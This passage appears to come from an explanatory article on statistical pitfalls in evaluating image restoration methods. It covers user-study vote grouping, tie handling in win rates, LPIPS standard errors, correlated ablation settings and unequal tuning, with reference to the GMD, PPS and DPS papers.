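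Votes from one person are also related, because some people always prefer the sharper picture. The analysis therefore has to group votes by both image and rater. This applies, for example, to the votes on MagnifiQ and FaithDiff in Reddy and colleagues' study, where each person judged many photographs. One way is to use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws images and raters separately at random with replacement and recalculates the share of votes each time. The bootstrap is safe here because a share of votes, unlike FID, has no bias that depends on sample size.

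*Generative Manifold Distillation* (Hu, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates with 95% confidence intervals, which is still unusual in restoration. Its method, GMD, adapts a restoration model to a new kind of damage without matching clean photographs. A large text-to-image model cleans up the restored pictures, and the restoration model then trains on the best of them. Fifty people judged the deblurring results and 60 the super-resolution results. They saw two unlabelled pictures side by side and chose the one with fewer defects, or the more appealing one if the quality was equal. They could also answer "Equally Good/Bad".

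GMD clearly beat all the leading rivals. But Hu and colleagues don't explain how they grouped the votes, so their intervals could be too narrow if they treated every vote as independent instead of allowing for repeated images and raters. They also don't explain how they counted ties, which can change the win rate. If 40% of votes go to one method, 20% to the other and 40% to neither, the first method's win rate is 40% of all votes, 67% if ties are excluded, or 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Raters were also asked about quality, not faithfulness, so they had no reason to penalise convincing invented detail.

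People's preference for GMD in the user study is much better evidence of an improvement than the change in LPIPS. On the 300 test images from REDS, a collection of video frames, GMD lowered the original model's LPIPS from 0.183 to 0.179, the same gap of 0.004 as in the invented test. If the standard deviations and correlation were also the same, the gap would be 1.9 standard errors with 300 independent images, and fewer if frames from the same video are alike.

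### Seventy of seventy-two settings

Some papers count the settings in which one method scores better instead of calculating errors. Luo and Huang did this in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see what it contributes. At each step, PPS moves the image towards one that fits the damaged input, then applies a correction called manifold projection, which keeps the image at a suitable distance from the diffusion model's prediction. Luo and Huang compared this correction with drawing the next image directly from an approximate distribution of images that fit the input. LPIPS was lower with manifold projection in 70 of 72 settings.

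The 72 settings are far from independent, so this one-sided result can't be judged as if they were independent coin tosses, for which it would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tests. The settings combine four tasks, two datasets, three noise levels and three assumptions about the uncertainty of an intermediate estimate. All 36 settings for faces use the same 100 faces, and all 36 for ImageNet use the same 100 photographs. If projection happened to suit those particular faces, it could win in many of the 36 face settings for the same reason. Luo and Huang also used one seed, 1234, for every experiment.

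The count also gives equal weight to large and tiny changes. PPS in its final form uses only one of the three assumptions, which sets the uncertainty to zero. Both increases in LPIPS occur there, as do two settings that tie to three decimal places. These are the results for that version:

| Task | Average fall in LPIPS | Falls, ties and rises |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 0.085 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Motion deblurring | 0.025 | 5, 0, 1 |
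| Super-resolution | 0.009 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Gaussian deblurring | 0.004 | 4, 1, 1 |

Chance is not a realistic explanation for such a large improvement in inpainting, even with 100 images per dataset. For Gaussian deblurring, the average fall is about one standard error if the differences vary as much as in the invented test. The 70 wins are therefore good evidence that projection helps inpainting, but weak evidence that it helps every task.

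A better analysis would average the LPIPS difference for each photograph over all its settings, then calculate a standard error from the 100 averages in each dataset. That would use all the results without counting the same photograph 36 times.

The measured benefit of projection also depends on what it is compared with. In a second ablation, Luo and Huang removed the projection and retuned the rest of the method. LPIPS was worse without projection in all 24 settings, and even for Gaussian deblurring it was worse by 0.078 to 0.152. Projection is therefore important within PPS, but direct sampling does nearly as well for Gaussian deblurring.

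### What pairing cannot fix

Pairing doesn't correct errors in the measure. If LPIPS ranks a colour cast and a blur in the wrong order on every image, a paired test will give the wrong ranking with high statistical significance. Pairing also doesn't remove the method-dependent bias that Chong and Forsyth found in FID. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to see. With 100,000 images in the invented test, a difference of 0.0004 would be 3.5 standard errors.

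Unequal tuning can affect a comparison more than any of the random errors. Luo and Huang sensibly tuned PPS on images outside the test, choosing a setting for each task and noise level. For DPS, they chose new settings at the two higher noise levels but kept the official ones at the lowest. Both methods restored the same 100 faces at every noise level. In super-resolution, DPS scored 24.24 dB with the least noise and 25.46 dB with three times as much. More noise can't make the task easier, so the official setting was probably a poor one for this test. PPS led DPS by 4.54 dB at the lowest noise level but by only 1.18 dB at the next, where DPS had a slightly better LPIPS, 0.280 against 0.284.

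A method also has an unfair advantage if its model was trained on the test photographs, because the model may have partly memorized what the mask covers. Giving both methods the same photographs doesn't remove this advantage if only one model was trained on the originals. Hu and colleagues kept the test images out of the adaptation stage, but when a model is first trained on billions of pictures from the internet, those pictures may include popular test sets.

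The standard error only measures uncertainty for the kind of images and damage in the test. A method that is clearly better at filling square holes in aligned portraits may still be worse at removing scratches from old street photographs. Testing more portraits would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't show which method removes scratches better.
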